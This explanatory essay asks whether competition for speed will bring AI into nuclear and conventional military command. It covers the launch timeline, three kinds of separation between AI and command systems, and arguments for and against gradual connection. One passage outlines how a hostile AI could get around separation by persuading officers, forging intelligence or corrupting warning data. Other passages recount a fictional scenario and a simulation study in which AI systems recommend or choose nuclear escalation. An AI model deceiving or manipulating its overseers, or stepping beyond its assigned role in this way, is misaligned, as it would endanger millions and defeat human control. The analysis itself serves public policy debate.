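# Will Pressure for Speed Connect AI to Nuclear and Conventional Military Command?

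## How nuclear and conventional forces are commanded, and what keeps AI apart from them

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a leader learns of an attack and orders the use of nuclear weapons. The American version has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The armed services added to it piece by piece from the 1950s on, without an overall design, and *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) notes that people who work on it often call it a patchwork. Armies already use AI in conventional war, and the question is whether the wish to decide faster will also bring AI into NC3 and connect systems that used to be separate. The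 answer depends on how NC3 works minute by minute and on what it means to keep AI apart from it. Most of the detail below concerns the United States.

### From a satellite to a launch crew

The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, assigned NC3 five functions, which *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists: detecting an attack and working out what kind it is, planning, bringing the president into a conference, receiving and executing the president's orders, and managing the forces. Following a single warning helps show how these functions fit together, and *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) does this for a Russian missile attack on the United States. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, argued against keeping missiles ready for quick launch, and the timings in his account are his own estimates, not official figures.

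About a minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust and sends the data to several warning centers at once. The two most important commands at this stage are NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, and Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the US nuclear forces. By minute four, their warning teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that the threat is real. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, describes how human analysts interpret the data and consider the international situation, so they might read the same signal differently in a quiet week than during a war.

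If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call whichever advisers they can reach, between minutes four and nine. The STRATCOM commander then has about a minute to describe the threat, the likely deaths and the possible responses, and to recommend one. Around a dozen senior officials and commanders could be on the line. Blair adds that some have failed to join in time, in exercises and in real events, and that they only listen unless the president asks for their views. The president doesn't need anyone's agreement to order a launch. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

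Most of the planning is done by then. STRATCOM keeps a stock of prepared strike options, and a military aide who stays close to the president reportedly carries a book of them in a briefcase called the "football". A president with hours to decide could ask for a new plan, but one with only minutes chooses from the book.

Between minutes 10 and 15, ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight and confirm the attack. The president can deliberate until about minute 17, then tells the Pentagon's war room which option to execute and proves his or her identity with codes from a personal card. By minute 20 the war room has sent a message half the length of a tweet. It contains the chosen option, the launch time, and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Launch crews compare the authentication codes with their own, target and unlock the missiles, and transmit the launch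 signal by minute 22. Over the next five minutes the intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) leave their silos. Submarines start firing between minutes 35 and 40, and bombers take 8 to 12 hours.

Managing the forces goes on all the time, so it is not a separate step in this sequence. It includes assigning and training crews, maintaining weapons, raising or lowering alert levels, and finding out what survived after a strike. It also determines which weapons are available for use. According to Chambers and colleagues, only ICBMs and the missiles on submarines at sea are ready at very short notice, because bombers do not normally stand on alert.

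In Blair's timeline, the first Russian warheads land at minute 27, just as the last American ICBM launches. The timeline has no slack, so if the warning teams need two more minutes, the president has two fewer. Blair's figures leave a decision window of roughly seven minutes between a credible warning and the last moment when crews could still carry out an order. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts give the president less than ten minutes, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three at most. All of these estimates are reconstructions from outside the government, and they are not fully independent, because the Congressional Research Service (2024) quotes Blair for its launch times (two minutes for Minuteman ICBMs and 15 for submarines).

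A missile fired from a submarine near the US coast could arrive in about 15 minutes, half the flight time of one launched from Russian territory. On Blair's schedule, the president would still be deliberating when it landed.

### The rules behind the sequence

NC3 has to meet what the Pentagon calls the always/never requirement: nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never launch or detonate otherwise. Cortino and Murphy describe these two demands as opposed to each other. Under the existing safeguards, two operators must act together, no single person knows enough to complete the critical steps alone, and electronic locks on most weapons stay shut until a valid code arrives. These safeguards make an unauthorized launch harder, but they also add ways for an authorized launch to fail or come too late. The designers of the locks accepted that risk and,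 as Hays points out, wanted the locks to slow the process down so that people would have a last chance to intervene. Faster software would plainly help with "always", but its effect on "never" depends on which of these delays it removes.

Another rule for warning, called dual phenomenology, requires confirming an attack with two independent kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, usually infrared satellites and radar. A fault or trick of the light that causes a false alarm in an infrared sensor is unlikely to cause the same one in a radar at the same time. The rule applies to the judgment that an attack is under way, and the process can start before that judgment is made. In Blair's timeline the president is already on the line before any radar has detected a missile, and Hays thinks a satellite indication alone might be enough to wake the president. Better computers can do little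 to shorten the gap between the two confirmations, because a ground radar cannot detect a missile until it flies into view.

Whether a president would really have to act inside those minutes depends on what would be left afterwards. A state has a second-strike capability if its forces can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate. For the United States that mostly means submarines, which an enemy cannot at present find in sufficient numbers while they are at sea. Bombers can leave their bases if warning comes early enough. ICBMs sit in silos at known locations, and the only way to save them from a large, accurate strike is to fire them first. Launch on warning means doing that: firing after sensors report an attack but before its warheads land. It requires early detection, a quick presidential decision and a rapid launch by commanders in the field, in the description that Blair (2020), in *Loose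 Cannons*, gives. (The labels vary. Lewis calls the same thing launch under attack, a term that Hays reserves for firing after the first detonations.)

Analysts disagree about how heavily the United States relies on this option. Chambers and colleagues write that several administrations have had a policy of not relying on it. They think the pressure to use it would be high only in a massive attack on US nuclear forces that looked likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. They would still keep the option because it complicates an attacker's plans. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts believe prompt launch was the leading option during the Cold War and shaped the command system. The government prefers to keep adversaries uncertain about how much it relies on the option.

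Chambers and colleagues also object to describing the process as a sprint. A president and advisers would go back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing responses, perhaps many times, and could decide to do nothing. Chambers and colleagues think the United States would be most likely to use nuclear weapons in reply to an enemy's nuclear strikes in a regional war, when it might have hours or days to decide. The best argument for automation comes from the half-hour race that NC3's builders prepared for, and it applies poorly to a crisis that lasts three days.

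### How conventional command differs

In almost all military matters, the president gives objectives and guidance and leaves the execution to commanders, a practice called mission command. Chambers and colleagues explain that for nuclear weapons, the president must instead authorize a specific course of action, in more operational detail than for most other decisions.

A conventional campaign involves many smaller decisions, such as which radar to jam, which convoy to strike and where to send fuel, made day after day for weeks. People well below the president have the authority to make most of them, and they usually find out whether they were right. Mistakes still kill people, but a staff can notice that software picks bad targets and correct or discard it before the war ends. Nuclear command gives no such chance to learn, because no state has ever used its modern launch system in a real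 attack and nobody can recall an ICBM after launch. An army might reasonably accept an error rate in a target-sorting tool that would be unacceptable in a system for reporting nuclear attack.

Nuclear and conventional forces also share equipment. Some of the radars that warn of nuclear attack double as missile defense sensors, and the hardened Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) communications satellites serve both kinds of forces, according to the Congressional Research Service. So a change that a military makes for conventional reasons can affect nuclear command without anyone deciding that it should.

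### What "AI in NC3" can refer to

Computers have been part of nuclear warning almost from the start. Hays recounts that SAGE, an American air defense network dating from the early 1950s, used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptor aircraft. People who say AI is coming to NC3 and people who say it has been there for decades can both be right, because they often use "AI" to mean different machines.

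Rule-based automation follows conditions that engineers wrote in advance. The same input always gives the same output, and a reviewer can read and test the rules. Missile warning software has long worked this way. It identifies a launch, computes the trajectory and passes the result to human operators to check. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, say that planners of nuclear systems have historically preferred this kind of transparent, predictable software.

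In machine learning, engineers give a program a large number of examples, and it adjusts itself until its outputs fit them. No one writes the rules it ends up with. Such a program can find patterns in sensor data that no one could have specified by hand. Mishra and Reiner mention programs that predict equipment failures, and a NORAD system called Pathfinder that combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. Machine learning is weaker in situations unlike its examples. No recordings of a real nuclear missile attack exist, so a warning system built this way would have to learn from tests and simulations.

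Large language models are machine learning systems trained on enormous quantities of text to produce more text. They can summarize reports, answer questions and propose plans, and when engineers connect them to other software they can carry out tasks on their own. Because they accept almost any input, testers can try only a tiny part of what a model might receive in use. The models also write false statements as fluently as true ones. Mishra and Reiner judged in September 2025 that the AI entering NC3 was still narrow, meaning built for one bounded task, but they expected military staffs to get far more general and autonomous decision tools within four or five years.

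The lines between these types are not always clear. Mishra and Reiner describe expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgment, as both deterministic and improving with experience, a description that fits two rather different designs. Officials can be even vaguer. In GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll, the commander of STRATCOM, listed sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command and control together as areas where a nation should use AI. Each of those jobs might need a different kind of program, with different ways of failing.

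### Three ways of keeping AI apart

"Separation" is just as loose a word and can mean three things. Technical separation means that no data path leads from an AI system or an outside network to the nuclear system. Functional separation means that AI may do some tasks, such as maintenance or sensor processing, but not others, such as transmitting launch orders. Decisional separation means that a person must decide on nuclear use, whatever machines contribute beforehand. A military can keep any one kind of separation while giving up another.

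The AEHF satellites lack technical separation. They must be able to carry nuclear orders, but Hays notes that in practice most of their use has been conventional. The system relies on encryption and a strict certification process, rather than isolation, to protect the orders. Functional and decisional separation still hold, because sharing a satellite does not give any AI the job of sending launch orders or take the decision away from the president.

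If the Pentagon installed a machine-learning program to help launch crews check whether an order is genuine, AI would be part of the chain that carries launch orders. That would end functional separation but not decisional separation, because the order would still begin with the president. Hays discusses a similar use and sees both promise and danger in it, since better verification could block a forged order but corrupted software could let one through.

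The reverse case is a fully automatic dead hand, which would launch retaliation by itself if the leadership died or lost contact. It would have no decisional separation, even with complete technical separation, because engineers could build it from sensors and fixed rules, without machine learning or a link to any outside network.

Governments commonly promise to keep a human in the loop, meaning that the process cannot go forward without a deliberate human action. This promise is mainly about decisional separation, so a government can keep it and still connect AI to much of the rest of the command system.

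The distinctions also matter for arguments about AI takeover, in which an AI system acts against the people who run it and gains lasting control. A hostile AI can directly misuse only the systems it can reach. If technical separation holds, it cannot send a launch order unless it finds someone to carry data across the gap. Conventional forces would probably give it many more opportunities, since they have more connected systems and more people with authority to act. But a hostile AI might also influence people by persuading an officer, forging intelligence or corrupting the data that officers see. Chambers and colleagues list as a current risk that a third party could hack the US warning system and insert a false attack, and an AI could be that third party. If a president then ordered a launch, no rule about human control would have been broken, because the president would have made the decision.

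## The forecast that competition will wear the separation down

People who expect AI to spread into nuclear command usually predict a long series of small decisions, each made for a good reason, that together leave little of the old separation. They rarely predict that a government will decide to connect everything at once. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026), who directs the US-based Arms Control Association, writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into both their conventional and nuclear command systems.

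No single author sets out the whole argument. Put together from several of them, it has five premises:

1. Rivals' speed makes slowness costly.
2. Sensors produce more data than human analysts can read.
3. Modernization makes connection cheap.
4. Each step toward connection is defensible alone.
5. Nobody reverses a step once forces depend on it.

The argument concludes that technical and functional separation will gradually disappear, and it depends most on the last two of its five premises. If someone with authority judged the steps as a whole, or if militaries regularly undid the ones that went badly, competition could go on for decades without wearing the separation down. The other three premises matter less. Fast rivals and excess data each give militaries enough reason to connect systems, so the argument needs only one of them. Cheap connection mostly affects the pace, since a determined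 military could also link old equipment at greater expense.

Most of the evidence about speed comes from conventional war, so people who make this argument also have to explain how pressure for speed there reaches nuclear command, and they often leave that explanation out.

### The evidence for the premises

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors turned to "Terminators" that made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, quotes him in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) and fears that states would automate just to keep up. In its *Final Report Executive Summary* (2021), the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress established, called it "an invitation to disaster" to defend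 without AI against adversaries operating at machine speed. The commissioners had in mind cyberattacks, drone swarms and missile attacks, where a defender may have only seconds to respond.

"Speed" can also mean how quickly a military adopts AI. Lawfare reports that Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, has said that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment between people and AI. Such a race could bring AI into command systems even where faster decisions have no military value. Scharre sees a danger that militaries will skip testing as they race. He cites the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft whose developers, under schedule pressure, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people, and the Pentagon continued the program.

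NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* gives the account of data volume that later writers cite most. Data now usually pass in a line, from a sensor through a series of people to a platform that can shoot. The commissioners expected AI to automate some of the intermediate stages, and later to turn the line into something like a web, in which software combines many sensors and platforms and sends information to people and machines in every domain. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, takes this passage to cover nuclear operations too, although the passage names no nuclear system. He has better evidence from STRATCOM, whose commander told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were now "integral" to its mission because they let it interpret vast data streams. Those streams could be anything from maintenance records to missile warning.

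Systems that share a standard are easier to connect because a new program can join without a custom-built link. The NSCAI asked the Pentagon to define, by the end of 2021, a joint network built on open standards, accessible to every service and linked to weapons. The Pentagon lists integration with NC3 "where appropriate" as a main line of work for CJADC2, its own effort to share data among all services and allies, according to Klare and Liang (2024) in *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, also from the Arms Control Association. They advise Congress to ensure that modernized nuclear systems reproduce the tasks and human checks of the old ones and add no extraneous software functions.

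The claim that each step is defensible alone is the easiest to support, because cautious people keep endorsing such steps. In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners insisted that only human beings should authorize nuclear use, but endorsed, in a footnote, AI for early warning, for detecting launches and for combining sensors to check a single sensor's report and weed out false ones. Scharre, in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, approved of image-recognition software that tracks mobile missile launchers and saw possible value in a program that would argue, during an alarm, that the alarm was false. Each of these uses is hard to object to, but a warning officer who had all of them would be reading machine output at nearly every stage.

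There is less evidence that nobody reverses a step. The reasons to expect it are familiar from other organizations, where staff lose the skills that software replaced and budgets assume the savings. Financial markets suggest a weaker version, in which people can add brakes even where they can't restore the old way of working. After automated trading contributed to sudden collapses in prices, regulators installed "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too quickly, but did not bring back human traders. Scharre points out that markets have a regulator who can impose brakes on all competitors, while states have nobody above them. That matters for a race between countries, but each government regulates its own command system and could remove a link without a rival's permission. It would keep the link only if it thought removing it would sacrifice too much speed or information.

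### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis defined a security dilemma as a situation in which the things one state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. The scholar Charles Glaser pointed out that making a rival less safe is not always bad for the state that does it, since it may deter an attack. It becomes a problem when the rival reacts and both end up no better off, or worse off. Scharre's historical example is poison gas in the First World War, which Germany pursued partly out of fear of French work on it. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained much.

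Scharre thinks this dilemma describes military AI better than "arms race" does. By one standard definition, an arms race means military budgets growing by more than 10% a year, and an outside estimate put AI at about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget in 2020. That figure is old, but the dilemma doesn't depend on heavy spending, because states can make each other less safe by getting faster.

In *AI and the Bomb*, as summarized in Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), the strategy scholar James Johnson argues that AI worsens the dilemma in three ways. Breakthroughs may come so fast that states want to move first. Civilian technology, such as communications satellites, can have hidden offensive uses, so a rival may misread peaceful products as threats. And private companies drive much of the development, and governments do not fully control them.

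The dilemma also explains how pressure can spread from conventional to nuclear forces without a shared network. Suppose one state builds drones and software that can find mobile missile launchers. A rival that relies on those launchers for its second-strike capability can't be sure what the drones are for. Klare and Liang think such a state might respond, in the short term, by putting more warheads on missiles that it could launch on warning. It would then need quicker and more certain warning, which AI might provide.

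Scharre considers a successful disarming strike very unlikely, because the attacker would have to find almost every weapon at the same time. But fear of such a strike can be enough to change a state's behavior, and he thinks it explains part of China's nuclear buildup. AI is not the only answer to that fear, since a state can also build more missiles and silos, as China has done.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) describes a more direct route, through efforts to stop an enemy's missiles before launch. The magazine's main example is Rhombus Power, an Air Force contractor that reportedly also tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government. One of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, about 25,000 of them accurate. This is evidence that militaries use commercial AI to watch other countries' nuclear forces, but not that anyone has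 connected the software to American warning or launch systems.

### Flash war

A "flash war" is a conflict in which automated systems on both sides react to each other so quickly that they escalate before people can understand or stop them. The name comes from flash crashes in financial markets. Scharre was using it by 2018, when he warned in an article carried by CNAS (2018) that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that markets have.

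Johnson (2022), in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, gives a fictional version of this forecast, set in the Taiwan Strait in 2025. The United States and China have each rushed an AI advisory system into service. The American one is still a prototype and is officially for logistics, cyber operations, space and energy management. At 6:30 one morning, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with and sinks an unmanned Chinese vessel. By 7:20, the American system has interpreted cyber intrusions and the movement of Chinese missile launchers as a major threat, and it recommends a show of force. The White House sends a bomber five minutes later. The Chinese system then warns of an American attack and advises a conventional strike on US bases, including Guam. Chinese leaders authorize the strike at 7:50. At 7:55, the American system recommends a limited nuclear strike.

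In Johnson's story, both governments authorize their nuclear strikes themselves, so decisional separation formally remains. Functional separation fails because a program brought in for logistics ends up recommending nuclear use. The story makes this mechanism easy to grasp, but as fiction it can't show how likely it is. Johnson chose to have the leaders accept each recommendation within minutes, and the disagreement is over whether real leaders would do the same.

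There are physical limits as well. Scharre notes that AI will not make missiles or aircraft fly much faster. He expects an exchange of missile salvos to take hours and a ground invasion to take days at least, while a conflict in cyberspace could unfold in minutes. He thinks large-scale war too fast for people to manage may be 30 or 40 years away, with cyber operations getting there much sooner. Flash war is therefore most plausible where human decisions are the slowest part of the process. (Hypersonic missiles might change some of these timings.)

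Experts who met with NSCAI representatives in November 2020 proposed a military counterpart to circuit breakers. Klare (2021) reports in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* that they wanted automated "tripwires" in command systems to block escalation unless a person approved it. The commissioners recommended that the United States, Russia and China agree to build them.

### Automated launch or gradual connection

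Some of these writers think competition could eventually take the decision itself away from people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a loop in warfare generally, in which AI speeds up combat, people can no longer decide well in the time available, militaries hand over more decisions, and combat speeds up again. Johnson is more hesitant. He finds a broad consensus against delegating launch decisions to AI, but calls it "fragile" and thinks it may not survive the temptation to move first. The NSCAI raised the possibility of another motive, that leaders might trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order.

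Most of the others expect AI to be connected to command but not to be given the decision to launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate that decision to AI, now or in the future, but that arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed already make people more likely to start a nuclear war. Scharre expects militaries to be very cautious about using AI to judge whether an attack is coming. He adds that another country automating its launch decision would not make it a good idea for the United States to do the same. Kimball, Klare and Liang support the human-in-the-loop rule but object that it leaves the use of AI unrestricted at every step before the decision.

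Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) make the boldest claim about connection in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, where they write that systems across all nine nuclear-armed states are shortening the time between detection and decision. They also concede that outsiders know almost nothing about how North Korea makes decisions, so they cannot know that the claim holds for all nine.

If the five premises hold and conventional pressure does reach nuclear command, they lead to connection. Automated launch also requires a government to see a gain in removing the person who decides, even after machines have sped up everything before the decision. The usefulness of better warning doesn't show that a government would see such a gain.

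### Why small risks might add up

A series of upgrades can be dangerous even if each one looks safe when reviewed alone. Suppose a military makes ten upgrades to its nuclear command system, each with an independent 95% chance of preserving the separation. The chance that all ten preserve it is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that at least one upgrade breaks it. If each upgrade had a 99% chance, the chance that all ten preserve the separation would be about 90%.

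The upgrades are probably not independent, though, because the same safety rules govern them all. In the extreme case, all ten upgrades preserve separation or all ten break it, depending on whether the rules have a gap. The whole series then has the same 95% chance of preserving separation as a single upgrade. If the upgrades shared only some of the rules, the chance would fall between 60% and 95%.

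Shared rules also carry a risk, because one gap in them can affect every upgrade. Rules that strictly protect launch orders but ignore warning data would miss any problem with that data. Two upgrades might also be safe separately but open a path when combined, and reviewing each one alone could miss it. But the calculation assumes that nobody repairs a breach. If engineers found and closed half of the breaches, the chance that the separation survives ten independent upgrades would rise from 60% to about 78%.

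### What would count against the forecast

A forecast of slow erosion without dates is hard to refute, because its proponents can always answer that it is too early to judge. A government that keeps its promise to leave launch decisions to people wouldn't refute it either, since most proponents expect that. Better evidence against the forecast would be a military refusing a connection that was cheap and useful. For example, a nuclear power might finish replacing its warning and communications equipment and leave no data path into it from conventional networks. Reviewers might reject an upgrade that looked safe by itself because of what earlier upgrades had already connected. Or a military might withdraw an AI tool from a nuclear task after relying on it for years.

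The forecast assumes that a rival's speed pushes a state to decide faster. If a state instead responded to a faster rival by spending its money on making its forces harder to destroy, that would be evidence against the forecast. The clearest evidence against it would be rival nuclear states building a physical gap between warning systems and launch authority and keeping it through a serious crisis, when the pressure to close it would be greatest. Klare and Liang want a person to carry the warning system's results to the system that authorizes nuclear use, and Kimball wants warning algorithms to stay physically disconnected from launch authority.

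## The argument that nuclear command will stay slow, segmented and human

Militaries adopt AI to save time, money or staff, or to do things that people do badly. Those who doubt the forecast think nuclear forces face little of that pressure, whatever happens in conventional war, and that nuclear commanders have unusually strong reasons to refuse AI. AI Frontiers published the fullest recent statement of this view in June 2026. The article responds to alarm over a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. For that to happen in reality, a leader would have to ask a model whether to launch, or hand it the decision beforehand, and the article predicts that no government will do either.

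The essay mainly makes the case for a human decision. The claim that the rest of NC3 will also stay slow and segmented depends on other arguments, the first of which is about submarines.

### Submarines can wait

A state whose submarines will survive an attack can retaliate the next day, so it has little reason to decide faster. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that getting rid of silo-based ICBMs would reduce a state's danger from a mistaken warning, because the state would no longer need to launch on warning. A government that feels short of time could therefore change its forces and keep its existing computers.

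But the United States and China still keep ICBMs in silos, so a warning of attack would put their leaders under pressure to launch them, no matter how safe their submarines are.

A submarine can survive a strike that kills the president, but its crew still needs a valid order from someone. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former US officials, the host imagines authority passing down the list of successors after an attack on Washington until it reaches "some colonel somewhere". A government with submarines doesn't have to rush to save its weapons, but it might still want faster warning and communications to save the people who command them.

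The submarines may not stay hidden, either. Lin warns that an adversary might combine AI with advanced sensors to find them, which would make a disarming first strike more tempting. Neighbors such as India and Pakistan would also have even less time to respond than the half hour an ICBM takes to cross the globe, according to the Russian-language outlet RTVI's summary of an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando in the journal *Survival*.

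### A false launch costs more than a late one

Launching on a false alarm could start a nuclear war, while waiting too long during a real attack could lose some missiles. Suppose a faster procedure would improve the outcome of a real attack by *G*, and a false launch would do harm *C*. Over some period, a state expects *r* real attacks, and the faster procedure adds *f* false launches. The procedure is worth adopting only if *rG* is greater than *fC*. If *C* is 100 times *G*, it must cause fewer than one extra false launch for every 100 real attacks. No state has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, but false alarms have happened several times, so even a tiny increase in errors could outweigh the benefit. Secure submarines strengthen the argument because they reduce *G*.

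This calculation has a weak point, because it treats the number of real attacks as fixed. If an enemy thinks slow procedures would let a first strike succeed, slowness could make an attack more likely, and the benefit of speed would then include preventing some wars. This objection is much weaker for a state with submarines that an enemy can't find.

A second difficulty is that speed and accuracy don't always conflict. Lin thinks AI could resolve contradictory warning signals faster, although it could also produce more false signals in some circumstances. Software that finished the analysis sooner and left every human check in place would give the president more time to think. The difference in consequences is a very good reason to keep those checks, but it isn't a reason to reject such software.

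### Leaders keep their most important power

The AI Frontiers author doubts that elected politicians would defer to an AI even on a Supreme Court nomination, and thinks authoritarian leaders are even less willing to let anyone or anything decide for them. In this view, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping gave up nothing when they promised in 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, because neither would have considered handing it to an AI.

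China is the main example. Its Chairman Responsibility System puts the chairman of the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Communist Party runs the armed forces, personally in charge of all the commission's work. Xi holds that post. According to *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge*, by the political scientist Holly Snape, the state constitution has contained the rule since 1982, but the Party added it to its charter only in 2017, under Xi. The chairman must approve troop operations and senior appointments and sign every document the commission issues. Even the vice chairmen need his permission to leave Beijing and inspect troops. In January 2026, the military's newspaper accused two of the most senior generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, of "seriously trampling" on the system.

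Snape writes about the armed forces as a whole, but the evidence on nuclear forces supports the same conclusion. A study by a US Air Force think tank, reported by the Washington Times (2024), concluded that Xi holds the ultimate authority to launch and that China's regional commands are probably not in the chain of command for a nuclear strike. Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People’s Republic of China* dates the commission's direct command of the missile forces to 1967. When strict control conflicted with making the missiles more likely to survive an attack, Chinese leaders chose control. That choice is better evidence than any speech or regulation, because they accepted a greater risk of losing missiles in an attack.

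However, an autocrat who fears his own officers might want a dead hand, a machine that could carry out his wishes after his death when his subordinates might hesitate. Unlike those officers, it can't plot a coup, so he could regard it as a way of keeping power. (The Soviet Union built a dead hand called Perimeter.) A leader might also give up some control to make a threat more believable. In an experiment described in War on the Rocks, British members of parliament and the public were asked to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and made a nuclear threat against any NATO country that came to help. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it.

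China's Chairman Responsibility System could also draw AI into the work that comes before a decision. Snape describes the system as partly a way of getting accurate information to the chairman quickly, through reporting rules, inspections and "information services" that select what is useful. Xi can't read all the material behind every decision he must approve, and software could sort it for him without reducing his formal powers. The system therefore strongly supports decisional separation but may work against functional separation.

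### What voters would tolerate

Elected leaders have another reason for restraint, according to the AI Frontiers article, which predicts that voters would quickly punish a leader who proposed trusting AI with nuclear war. As evidence, it notes that only 3% of Americans believe we should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time".

The 3% figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 American adults. Respondents said how often they thought they could trust AI-generated information of any kind, and 3% chose the highest of four answers, "almost all of the time". Another 18% chose "most of the time", 49% "only some of the time" and 27% "hardly ever". The 3% is accurate, but it makes trust look rarer than it is, and the question wasn't about nuclear weapons. Distrust also may not last. AP-NORC (2026) found that confidence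 in AI information had improved somewhat since 2024, although 49% of adults still had little or none.

Other polls fit the argument better. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), 79% of Americans said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, with equal shares of Democrats and Republicans holding this view. In a July poll by YouGov (2026), 73% did not trust AI to make ethical decisions and 11% did. Neither question mentions nuclear launch, but people are probably at least as cautious about nuclear weapons as about other weapons.

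Public opinion on autonomous weapons changes when the survey question mentions rivals. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report that Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons by 48% to 39%, but supported it by 53% to 32% if other countries developed them first. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. But people who saw greater risks in AI supported its military use more overall, perhaps because they thought their country would need it against other countries that had it.

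People also seem comfortable with AI that assists a human. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to suppose that an AI had proved more accurate than a person at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted both, 14% wanted only the human and 3% only the AI. More of the Americans in Vigers and Lall's survey expected AI to improve the detection of military threats than to reduce it. A president would probably face the outcry that the essay predicts for letting AI choose whether to launch, but probably not for buying better warning software.

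Public opinion does influence officials' views on nuclear use, but it can increase their support as well as reduce it. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and on government employees in Britain and the United States. Public support made them more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none.

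### Most targets stay where they are

In conventional war, AI is most useful for the cycle of finding a target, striking it and checking the result, which forces repeat thousands of times. An AI Frontiers article gives the example of the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, and Iranian crews then tried to fire hidden missiles before US drones found them. Nuclear planners mostly aim at large targets chosen in advance, and they don't expect to repeat the cycle for months. Lin considers AI less risky for preplanned targets than for targets it picks in real time, because people have time to check its output.

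The Iranian missiles show where this argument is weakest, since some of the most important nuclear targets are also mobile launchers. Planners have to find a launcher, and its location is useless once it drives away. Adaptive targeting, which means revising strike plans during a war as targets move or a leader's aims change, also creates demand for quick analysis. It would matter most in a regional war lasting days, the kind of war in which Chambers and colleagues think the United States would be most likely to use nuclear weapons. Prepared options need little AI, but AI might help if a president wanted a new option by the evening.

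### No nuclear war to learn from

Warning software has no real attack to learn from. Software for advising leaders has the same problem, because engineers have no past nuclear war to check its recommendations against. A trustworthy system would also have to withstand false data from an enemy, which has proved very hard to achieve, according to the AI Frontiers article. Orlando points out that AI also has trouble recognizing its own mistakes.

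In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer and caused a false alarm. Lin thinks an AI that combined the data from every warning sensor would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic tape contains the same data a real attack would produce, and only someone who could look beyond the sensors could tell the difference.

The shortage of data affects some jobs much more than others. Lin asks whether users can check an output against a "ground truth", meaning a known correct answer. Maintenance software passes this test because mechanics can see whether a part was failing, but software that judges an enemy's intentions doesn't. The test would allow AI into much of NC3. Chris McGuire, one of the former officials on ChinaTalk, insists that the launch decision must stay with the president, but he calls the slogan "no AI in NC3"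 profoundly wrong, arguing that AI would greatly improve warning and detection. The technical objections are also only advice to governments, and a frightened government might not follow it.

### Certification and safety culture

Nuclear organizations check their people and equipment with unusual care, and any new system has to pass those checks. Lin describes the US Personnel Reliability Program, which certifies the people who work with nuclear weapons and nuclear command systems, then keeps evaluating them. They can lose their certification over financial trouble, alcohol problems or misuse of a computer. Lin also says that nobody can follow how advanced machine learning reaches its conclusions. An organization this careful about its technicians is unlikely to install such a program casually.

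Officials have also favored restraint. McGuire recalls that in mid-2021, while working at the White House, he suggested that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions. Pentagon staff thought the idea was weird and asked why anyone would do such a thing. His fellow guest, Pranay Vaddi, says that nuclear specialists already had enough to worry about, including modernization programs that were late and over budget.

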